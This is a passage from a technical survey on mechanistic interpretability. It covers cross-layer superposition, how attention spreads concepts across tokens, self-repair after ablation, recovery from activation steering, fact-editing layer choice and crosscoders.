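Training can spread a computation over layers when no single layer has enough neurons for it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs x, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Each input was between −1 and 1 and usually zero. The network had only 50 neurons for these 100 functions, 25 in each of two successive MLPs. To find which neurons computed each function, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly the input affected a neuron by how strongly that neuron affected the matching output. Neurons in both MLPs had large products for the same function.

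*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with three MLPs of 17 neurons each and 102 functions. The method splits a network's weights into pieces so that each input needs as few of them as possible. In the weights that read from the residual stream, it found pieces that each matched one function and used neurons in all three layers, but the results depended on the random seed.

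It is less certain whether these networks compute in superposition. A network with 50 neurons could compute 50 functions with one neuron each and ignore the rest, and in the original one-layer version of the task, trained networks seemed to do better than that. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up. The residual stream slightly mixed the inputs, which in effect added a mixing term to the target, and fitting that term improved the score. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. The versions with two and three MLPs use the same task and the same kind of embedding, so the doubt extends to them. They show that layers can share the computation of a function, but perhaps not that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons.

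A later experiment did produce superposition by training. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) dropped the residual connection and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square, so that ignoring any function completely would raise the loss sharply. The network still learned only half of the functions when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power. Each function used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. When the experimenters moved one function's pattern of activity onto another function's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second function in every pair they tested.

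That network had a single layer, so it can't show whether superposition would extend across layers. Trained solutions may also differ from the constructed ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy study of the all-pairs AND problem, reports dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions rely on sparse connections.

### Evidence from language models

There is much less evidence for cross-layer superposition in real language models. Shi and colleagues (September 2026) cite the gradual formation of features observed by Lindsey and colleagues as consistent with it, but repeat the caveat that this could instead be amplification.

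Ablating individual neurons also gives weak evidence for this. The survey describes work by Gurnee and colleagues in which ablating a neuron that responds to French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently depends less on any one neuron for French. The other neurons it uses may be in the same layer or in different ones, and they may duplicate the computation rather than each do part of it.

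Cross-layer transcoders trained on real models also spread their latents widely across layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how much of each latent's output weight goes to layers after the one it reads from, in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The share was generally above 0.8 for latents that did not correspond to a single neuron, and about 0.5 for a group of late-layer latents that did. High values partly reflect how many later layers a latent can write to. In the 16-layer Llama model, a latent that reads from the first layer and writes equally to all 16 would have a share above 0.9. Even a surprisingly high share would not be evidence for split computation over amplification, because these transcoders can't be used to distinguish the two.

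Decomposing the weights could give more direct evidence, because it aims to identify the parts of the network that carry out a computation rather than traces of the result. According to Shi and colleagues, the largest model tested this way so far is a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. A successor to the toy-model methods found pieces of this model that span several attention heads, but those heads are within a single layer rather than across layers. The decomposition is also incomplete, because a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

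## How a concept is spread over token positions and attention patterns

A feature that several layers compute together still ends up as one direction in one token's vector after the last of those layers has added its part. But attention also spreads concepts across token positions. A fact about a person may be represented at the last token of the person's name, at a comma later in the sentence, or only in the attention between two tokens.

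### Names and their attributes

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership) that are at different tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J do this, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax so that one token receives nothing from another. They stopped the final token from attending to the subject, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drop at lower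 layers. The final token therefore receives the relation first and information about the subject later.

Before that second transfer, the model gathers associations at the subject's last token, the only token in the name that can attend to all of it. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector there, took the top 50 tokens and measured the share that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the name's starting vectors in GPT-2. Early MLPs add most of these associations, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment. Zeroing the early MLP outputs at that token, ten layers at a time, lowered the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

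Attention then extracts one attribute. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output at the final token in at least one layer pointed most strongly to the answer the model went on to give. At the subject token, that answer's average rank was only about 1,000. When the final token could not attend to the subject at all, extraction still occurred for 30.2% of the prompts. Other tokens may already have picked up the attribute, or the relation alone may have made the answer easy to guess.

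Ablating "Apple" at the token "Music" therefore works only at layers after the early MLPs have written the attribute and before attention copies it to the final token.

Later work keeps this outline but changes some details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found that early attention layers at the subject's last token also matter in most Qwen models, often more than the MLPs do. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, disrupting the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated reduced the effect by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the MLP layers. But blocking the attention output over five consecutive early layers substantially reduced the number of related attributes. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take another path when one attention route is blocked.

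*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that attention heads reading the subject also copy attributes other than the requested one. For a prompt about the country of the Colosseum, the model ranks "Italy" first and "Rome" third. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) suggests that late MLPs at the final token also use the subject information to promote the answer, so attention may not produce the answer alone. The transfer itself seems robust. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout experiment in English and other languages, and in both cases the subject and relation reached the final token in layers 10–20.

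### Summaries at punctuation

Information about a whole clause can collect at a token that has little meaning of its own. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". They measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" and then patched in values from a story with the preferences reversed.

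Patching the whole phrase for each character ("John hates parties," and its counterpart), commas included, reduced the gap by 75%. Patching only the words reduced it by 38%, and only the two commas by 37%, so the commas carried about as much of the usable information as the words before them. Tigges and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed throughout, because otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the patched commas. When they patched the words, they also kept the commas at their original values, so the 38% is a rough estimate of what an edit to the words can achieve if it comes too late to change the commas.

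Patching a full stop has more effect, relative to patching the words before it, when more text follows. Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop and inserted irrelevant sentences after it, for example about the character's hat. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before them when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 extra tokens.

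They then tested real film reviews, where nobody had arranged for the commas to follow emotional phrases. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so nearly half of the drop came from the commas.

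*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single direction may not capture all of a model's sentiment representation, in which case the ablation would understate the role of the commas. The direction probably misses little at the commas, since replacing the entire comma vector with an average one lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than ablating the sentiment direction.

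How far this extends to other models is less clear. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) zeroed the vectors of nearly all tokens in GPT-2 except full stops and question marks. In layers 7 to 11, the model still answered questions well, but it did very badly when only the punctuation was zeroed, so punctuation was both sufficient and necessary there. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them. In DeepSeek, it was both only in the first layer. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and function words from the prompt lowers accuracy, especially on long texts. This is weaker evidence for summaries, because deleting words also makes the text harder to parse.

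### Pointers to a fact stored elsewhere

A token can also hold information about where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama 3 70B, using 80 short stories for which the model answered the question correctly. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

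The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the final token, it first computes a pointer indicating that the answer is the second drink. The token "coffee" holds a matching address alongside its content. A query computed from the pointer matches the key computed from the address, so attention brings "coffee" to the final token. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

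Their main experiment separates the pointer from the fact. They wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. They then copied the final token's vector from this story into the run on the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which was not the answer to either story. At these layers the vector meant "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

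Ablating a direction for coffee at the final token in layers 34–52 would therefore remove little or nothing, even though the model is about to say "coffee". The same edit could work after layer 56, and so could an earlier edit at the token "coffee".

An edit to a reference that the model uses can leave the answer unchanged. Prakash and colleagues swapped the first-or-second markers at the character and object tokens in layers 20–34. This changed the answer only when they held the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise the swap spread to both the pointer and the address, so the two still matched.

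The reverse problem arose when they added a sentence saying whether one character could see the other's actions. They tried to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink by patching in vectors from a story in which the character could see those actions. They patched one layer at a time, at the sentence about visibility, at the later question and answer tokens, or at both.

| Layer patched | Visibility sentence only | Question and answer only | Both |
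|---|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | works | fails | works |
| 24–31 | fails | fails | works |
| After 31 | fails | works | works |

In layers 24–31, patching the sentence changes only the address, and patching the later tokens changes only the pointer, so after either patch the two no longer match. This is direct evidence that an edit can fail at every position separately and succeed when it covers them together. The layer boundaries are approximate and the stories follow a template, but Prakash and colleagues report similar mechanisms in two other models and on a second dataset.

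*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two other mechanisms that models use alongside pointers based on order. The lexical mechanism locates the group containing the entity named in the question, here Carla. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer token and leads back to it, so it fails if someone patches the pointer into a text that lacks that token. If a model combines several mechanisms, correcting one pointer may leave another that still leads to the old answer.

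### Operations shared between attention heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer's heads carry out more separate operations than there are heads, with each operation split over several heads and each head taking part in several operations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a constructed example by Jermyn and colleagues in which two heads carry out five operations.

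He and colleagues looked for this in a trained model, Pythia-160M, by replacing each attention layer with a dictionary of about 6,000 simple attention units, each writing along a single direction. They then counted how many of the layer's 12 original heads it took to account for 90% of each unit. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and the remaining eighth needed more. Their main text says only about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches the share that need three or more. One unit predicts "you" when an earlier passage repeats, and two heads contribute to it almost equally.

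These are units of a learned dictionary, so the counts may partly reflect how the dictionary was trained. The counts also cover only one layer at a time, and He et al. note that their method would miss an operation spread over the attention of several layers.

Attention superposition is a bigger obstacle to editing heads than to editing the residual stream. Ablating one of the two heads for "you" would remove only about half of the signal. But both heads add their output to the same token's vector, so editing that vector after the layer can remove the whole signal.

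The attention pattern is harder to access this way. Whether token 9 attends to token 4 depends on a query computed from token 9's vector and a key computed from token 4's, so neither vector alone determines it. The visibility experiment is an example, since the model's behaviour depended on a match between two positions.

### Three carriers read by one token

Suppose the final token has one head that reads a concept from three earlier tokens, A, B and C. Each holds 10 units of the concept, and the head attends to them with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The final token then receives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 units.

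| Edit before the head runs | Units the final token receives |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Erase the concept at A | 5 |
| Erase it at B | 7 |
| Erase it at C | 8 |
| Erase it at A and B | 2 |
| Erase it at all three | 0 |
| Subtract 20 units at A | 0 |

Suppose a concept totals 20 units across several tokens, and token A holds 10, more than any other. Erasing the concept at A leaves half of it in the other tokens. Subtracting 20 units at A brings the total to zero, but A then holds −10 units, and any other token that attends to A receives the opposite of the concept. Some steering methods avoid this by spreading the edit over several tokens and choosing a strength for each.

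These figures assume that the attention weights stay the same. If erasing the concept also made the head stop attending to A, the weights of B and C would have to grow until they summed to one. If they kept their proportions, they would become 0.6 and 0.4, and the final token would receive 10 units, the same as before the edit, even though A had supplied half of that total.

One edit can still be enough. Subtracting 10 units at the final token after the head has run removes the whole concept there, no matter how many carriers contributed to it. This works if only the final token matters and no higher layer reads the carriers again. When the model writes a longer text, however, each new token becomes the final one and reads the three carriers, so the experimenter has to repeat the edit at every step.

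### Edits that leave the attention pattern unchanged

An edit to the vector of token j changes its attention score with a later token i only if the resulting change in j's key has a component along i's query. In Pythia-160M, a token's vector has 768 entries and each head's key has 64, so, ignoring rescaling, at least 704 independent directions in the token's vector have no effect on a given head's key. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that heads are typically even more selective, with each testing for a small subspace in each of the two tokens' vectors, though some heads do other things, such as detecting that two tokens are identical.

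Suppose token j has the vector (10, 3), where the first number is content and the second is an address. An attention head computes its key from the address alone and its value from the content alone. Erasing the content gives (0, 3). The key is still 3, so the final token attends to j as much as before but no longer receives the content. Changing the address instead would make the head attend to another token, even though the content at j is unchanged.

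A second reason is that the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. Adding the same vector to the keys of all tokens shifts every score for a given query by the same amount, so the attention pattern stays the same, as *DISCO* (2025) proves. Adding a vector to the queries does change the pattern, moving attention towards tokens whose keys align with that vector.

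A steering vector added to the residual stream at every token changes both queries and keys. The change in the keys mostly cancels out, but not completely, because the model rescales each token's vector by a different amount. *Don't Lose Focus* shows that the change in the queries redirects attention only if it shifts the scores of different keys by different amounts.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured how much attention patterns matter when steering refusal. They steered three models at one layer and every token, either to make them refuse harmless requests or to make them answer harmful ones. They then repeated the steering while forcing every head to use its attention pattern from the unsteered run, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. When they instead fixed the value vectors to those from the unsteered run,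 it lost 64%. The steering therefore worked mainly by changing the values that attention moves between tokens, and hardly at all by changing where the model attended.

This result covers one concept, chosen partly because steering works well on it. A concept that depends on which token attends to which might respond poorly to the same kind of vector. *Don't Lose Focus* also gives a case in which the attention pattern matters more. Steering queries to make a model more truthful drew attention away from tokens that the model needed for other tasks. Projecting out the directions that caused this restored performance on those tasks but weakened the effect on truthfulness.

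### After the information has moved

In models that accept images, the right position for an edit changes with depth. In LLaVA-Next 7B, an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which enter the language model as tokens alongside the text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set the residual stream to zero at all image tokens, one layer at a time, and had another model rate the coherence of the resulting descriptions. Zeroing the image tokens severely reduced coherence in early layers but had a negligible effect after layer 12.

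By then the relevant image information has already reached the text tokens. The edit also leaves the image tokens below layer 12 intact, so each new word of the description can still receive information from them in those layers. Linear probes on the image tokens could identify the object in the picture throughout the model, although the upper layers made little use of this information.

Steering showed the same pattern across layers. Rajaram and colleagues added the difference in means between two kinds of object at all image tokens. In early layers, this could turn hay bales on a farm into a picnic with pizza, but vectors of the same size had less effect in deeper layers.

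The zeroing experiment's measure is weak because a description can be coherent and still be wrong. Accuracy tests support the general picture, though the layer sometimes differs. *VisiPruner* (2025) removed the image tokens from layer 26 onwards, and accuracy on a set of visual questions fell only from 61.95% to 61.91%.

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) blocked the image's influence over five layers at a time. The largest losses came around layer 8 in a LLaVA model, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2. Blocking it at the very start of the network did no harm, because the information could still transfer in later layers. Early zeroing is catastrophic because it destroys the information permanently.

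*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that image information flows directly only to the final token and the tokens that mark who is speaking. Those markers have nothing to do with the picture, so an experimenter choosing tokens by meaning would be unlikely to pick them.

How late the image tokens remain useful also depends on the task. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed them above a chosen layer and found that early removal did little harm to one-token answers. Longer answers came close to their original meaning only if the image tokens stayed until late in the network. An edit to the image tokens at layer 15 might therefore leave a one-word answer unchanged but alter the details of a long description.

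## How models compensate when one site is edited

An edit at the right layer and token can still fail. Another component may hold a second copy of the concept, or later components may change their output and compensate for the loss.

### Two copies joined by OR

Suppose heads A and B each write a full copy of a concept, and a later component C responds if it receives at least one copy.

| Starting run | Edit | Does C respond? |
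|---|---|---|
| Concept present | None | Yes |
| Concept present | Ablate A | Yes |
| Concept present | Ablate B | Yes |
| Concept present | Ablate A and B | No |
| Concept absent | None | No |
| Concept absent | Patch in A from a run with the concept | Yes |

Ablating A alone therefore understates its role, and patching A in overstates it. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe the opposite case, in which C needs both inputs. Ablating either input then stops C, and patching in only one has no effect. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by running both tests.

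*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this problem, in which the measured effect of patching one component also includes its interactions with other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, the importance of some components depended on the state of others, so they looked either irrelevant or more important than they were.

In self-repair, a later component changes its output because of the ablation, whereas B in the OR example gives the same output whether or not A is there.

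### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first known case of self-repair comes from the 12-layer GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model's scores for the two names differed by 3.56 on average. Three late attention heads, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the final token.

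Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all the name movers with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is correct but keeps the grammar. The gap shrank by only 5%. They then searched for heads that now had a strong direct effect on the output, and called the top eight "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the original name movers, while the others behaved in various ways, such as copying both names equally.

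Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same circuit again. Removing the three name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the backups at their normal outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57, so the backups' growth had compensated for part of the loss.

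Another part of the repair came from heads that normally reduce the right answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined two of these heads, which lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. With the name movers removed, the model predicts that name less strongly, so these heads subtract less from its score. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

A fully dormant backup is hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that every measurement of such a backup in the unedited model can be identical to that of an irrelevant component. Their method therefore ablates each head once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are absent.

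### How much later layers restore

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer, as measured with the logit lens. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is swapped for its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because the swap can also disrupt later layers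 that rely on the original output.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation by later layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

That figure is an average for one model and one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3, or 60%.

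Self-repair occurred in every model family tested, mostly when the ablated head was in a later layer. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no single percentage describes it. Sometimes it overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

### Where the repair comes from

Later attention heads can do more of the ablated component's job, as the backup name movers do. In Chinchilla, this response from attention heads mattered most after ablations in earlier layers. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the model's response came from MLPs.

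Later MLPs can erase part of a head's signal. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 1 unit to an answer's score and a later MLP that subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The experimenter records 0.7 units of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

A few neurons do much of this erasing. In Llama 7B, the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases the one that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But different neurons do it on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an experimenter couldn't prevent the repair by switching off the same few neurons every time.

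Some of the repair needs no change in any head or neuron. Before the final output step, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a component often shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S′ is the factor after the ablation, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 units removed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide. The effect also depends on the ablation method. Setting one head's output to zero shortened the residual stream on every token tested, while replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on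 about 91% of tokens.

### Opposition that exists before the edit

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the signal in the unedited model. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by having each model judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

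Instead of only deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues set it to a series of levels λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have the values from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would stay flat and then jump. A component with a fixed opposition to the signal would follow a straight line:

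contribution to the correct verdict = b + γλ

The component's contribution at the halfway point is b, and a negative slope γ means it contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted most of the variation at two held-out levels. In Gemma 2 9B, one neuron went from lowering the correct verdict's score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the signal was weakened and reversed.

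This account allows for a dormant backup. If b = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes nothing at λ = 1 but 1 unit at λ = 0. As Gong and colleagues removed more name movers from GPT-2, the backups grew steadily, which also fits this account. When Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit, seven of the ten heads their edit could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes.

The scale also shows that ablation may do more than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero puts it at λ = −2, which is twice as far below the midpoint as the false statement's value and pushes the verdict towards "false". Replacing the neuron's value with an average over a balanced set of statements usually gives a λ closer to zero, but λ can still be far from zero for pairs whose values differ only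 slightly.

Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation here, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that swapping in the opposite value does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. The study covers only one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. The linear relationship also holds only between λ = −1 and 1.

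A more general form of opposition occurs between neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports it in five of seven model families, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. The outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. Scaling up one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, in nearly linear proportion. Removing the output sometimes made the next layer write in the missing direction instead.

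When an amount is added along one of the strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer cancels it almost completely for many of these directions but increases it by about half for others. In this linear approximation, a steering vector of 10 units would shrink to about 0 in the first case and grow to about 15 in the second. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such corrections may explain why steering often needs very large strengths, but they did not test this with steering vectors. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in that model.

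In two other studies, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) and *Subliminal Clocks* (2026), activations returned towards their normal course in the layers after a steering edit.

### Recovery in the text after steering

A steered model can also recover over many tokens by changing what it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. They added the direction of an unrelated SAE latent at one layer on every generated token, and set the strength so that a first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

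Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of steered answers, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The recovery was often incomplete. In one answer about probability that was steered towards body positions, the second attempt scored 75 but mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

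Much of this is a reaction to the text already written. When an unsteered model had to continue from an off-topic opening, it tried to correct itself in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. The steered model tried in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. But on-topic text did not explain all of the later improvement. Compared with having no opening text, the steered model's text improved 2.1 times as much after its own restart as it did when continuing an equally long on-topic opening.

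McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 latents that contribute to the restarts. Setting them to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random latents did not reduce it. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share to 31.7%.

These rates count only recoveries that are explicit in the model's output, so silent ones may be more common. An experimenter who checks only the first sentence of an answer would miss the recovery. Recovery could protect a model from malicious steering or undo steering meant to make it safer.

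### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers who edit a model's weights also have to choose which layer to edit. Kevin Meng, David Bau and others chose using causal tracing, a method that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests. The method adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at one token, usually over a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

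In causal tracing, early to middle MLP layers had the largest effects on average. Meng and colleagues therefore chose layer 6 of the 28-layer GPT-J for ROME, a method that replaces a fact by editing one MLP weight matrix. If causal tracing finds the right place to edit, ROME should work best on each fact at the layers where tracing locates it.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing effect predicts the success of an edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

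ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer's poor score probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But the result also held for other measures of success and other editing methods. Even when Hase and colleagues designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, the choice of layer still predicted success much better than the tracing effect did, and adding the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variance.

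Hase and colleagues don't dismiss causal tracing. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens, so it was useful for choosing a token position, though not for choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

They suggest this happens because a strong edit at one layer can override information from other layers. This is like patching in A in the OR example. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply the new fact, but not that it supplied the old one.

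MEMIT, a successor to ROME, is designed to edit many facts at once. It spreads its update over several layers, which keeps the change to each weight matrix smaller. Hase and colleagues found that tracing predicted editing success no better when they edited five layers instead of one, even for facts that tracing located within a few layers. Their results give no reason to think that spreading the update works by covering the layers where a fact is stored.

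### What a null result shows

If ablating a concept at one site doesn't change the model's behaviour, the behaviour doesn't depend on that site alone when the rest of the network can compensate. The model may still use the concept there in every normal run. The experimenter may also have ablated the wrong direction, or made the edit after other components had already read the concept.

Path patching can reveal a component's contribution that later components hide by compensating. It changes only what the component sends along chosen routes. In the GPT-2 circuit, Wang and colleagues changed what each head sent to the output without letting later heads respond. If this has a large effect but ordinary ablation has a small one, later components are probably compensating. A small effect from this kind of patching is harder to interpret, because the component may act mainly through other heads.

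Freezing later components at their normal outputs helps identify which of them compensate. Freezing the normalisation factors separates real changes from rescaling. When Gong and colleagues froze these factors, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so most of it did not come from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting outputs to zero, because this changes the length of the residual stream most.

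A large enough edit in any direction will change the text. An experimenter who makes an edit larger after a null result should therefore also try random directions of equal size, at the same layers and tokens. If these have the same effect, the change comes from general disruption and not from the concept.

Joint ablation is the most direct test for redundancy, but it needs a similar control because removing more components usually does more damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output. They removed each set and used their method to look for the backups. A backup ranked above another head 94% of the time when the name movers were removed, but only about 40% of the time, no better than chance, when a matched set was removed. The backups were therefore specific to the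 name movers and not a response to damage in general.

Joint ablation tests only the combinations researchers try, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with the full model by removing the same heads from both. The circuit and the model behaved similarly when random sets or whole groups of related heads were removed. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal made the gap between the two names' logits differ by up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, which is 87% of the full model's original gap.

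## Crosscoders: one set of features for many layers

To remove a concept from several layers, a researcher has to know which directions at those layers belong to it. A crosscoder links these directions by learning one dictionary for several layers. Each latent has a single activation per token but a separate direction at every layer, so one latent can represent a feature whose direction changes between layers. Separate SAEs don't link their latents across layers. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024.

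### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder takes one token's residual-stream vectors at L layers, h(1) to h(L). For each latent i, its encoder has a vector e(i, l) at every layer l. It takes the dot product at each layer and adds the results:

z(i) = ReLU(e(i, 1)·h(1) + … + e(i, L)·h(L) + b(i))

The decoder also has a vector d(i, l) for each latent and layer. It reconstructs every layer from the same activations z:

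ĥ(l) = z(1) d(1, l) + z(2) d(2, l) + … + c(l)

The constants b and c are learned. Training minimises

sum over l of ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + λ × sum over i of z(i) × (‖d(i, 1)‖ + … + ‖d(i, L)‖)

The second part, the sparsity penalty, multiplies each latent's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors.

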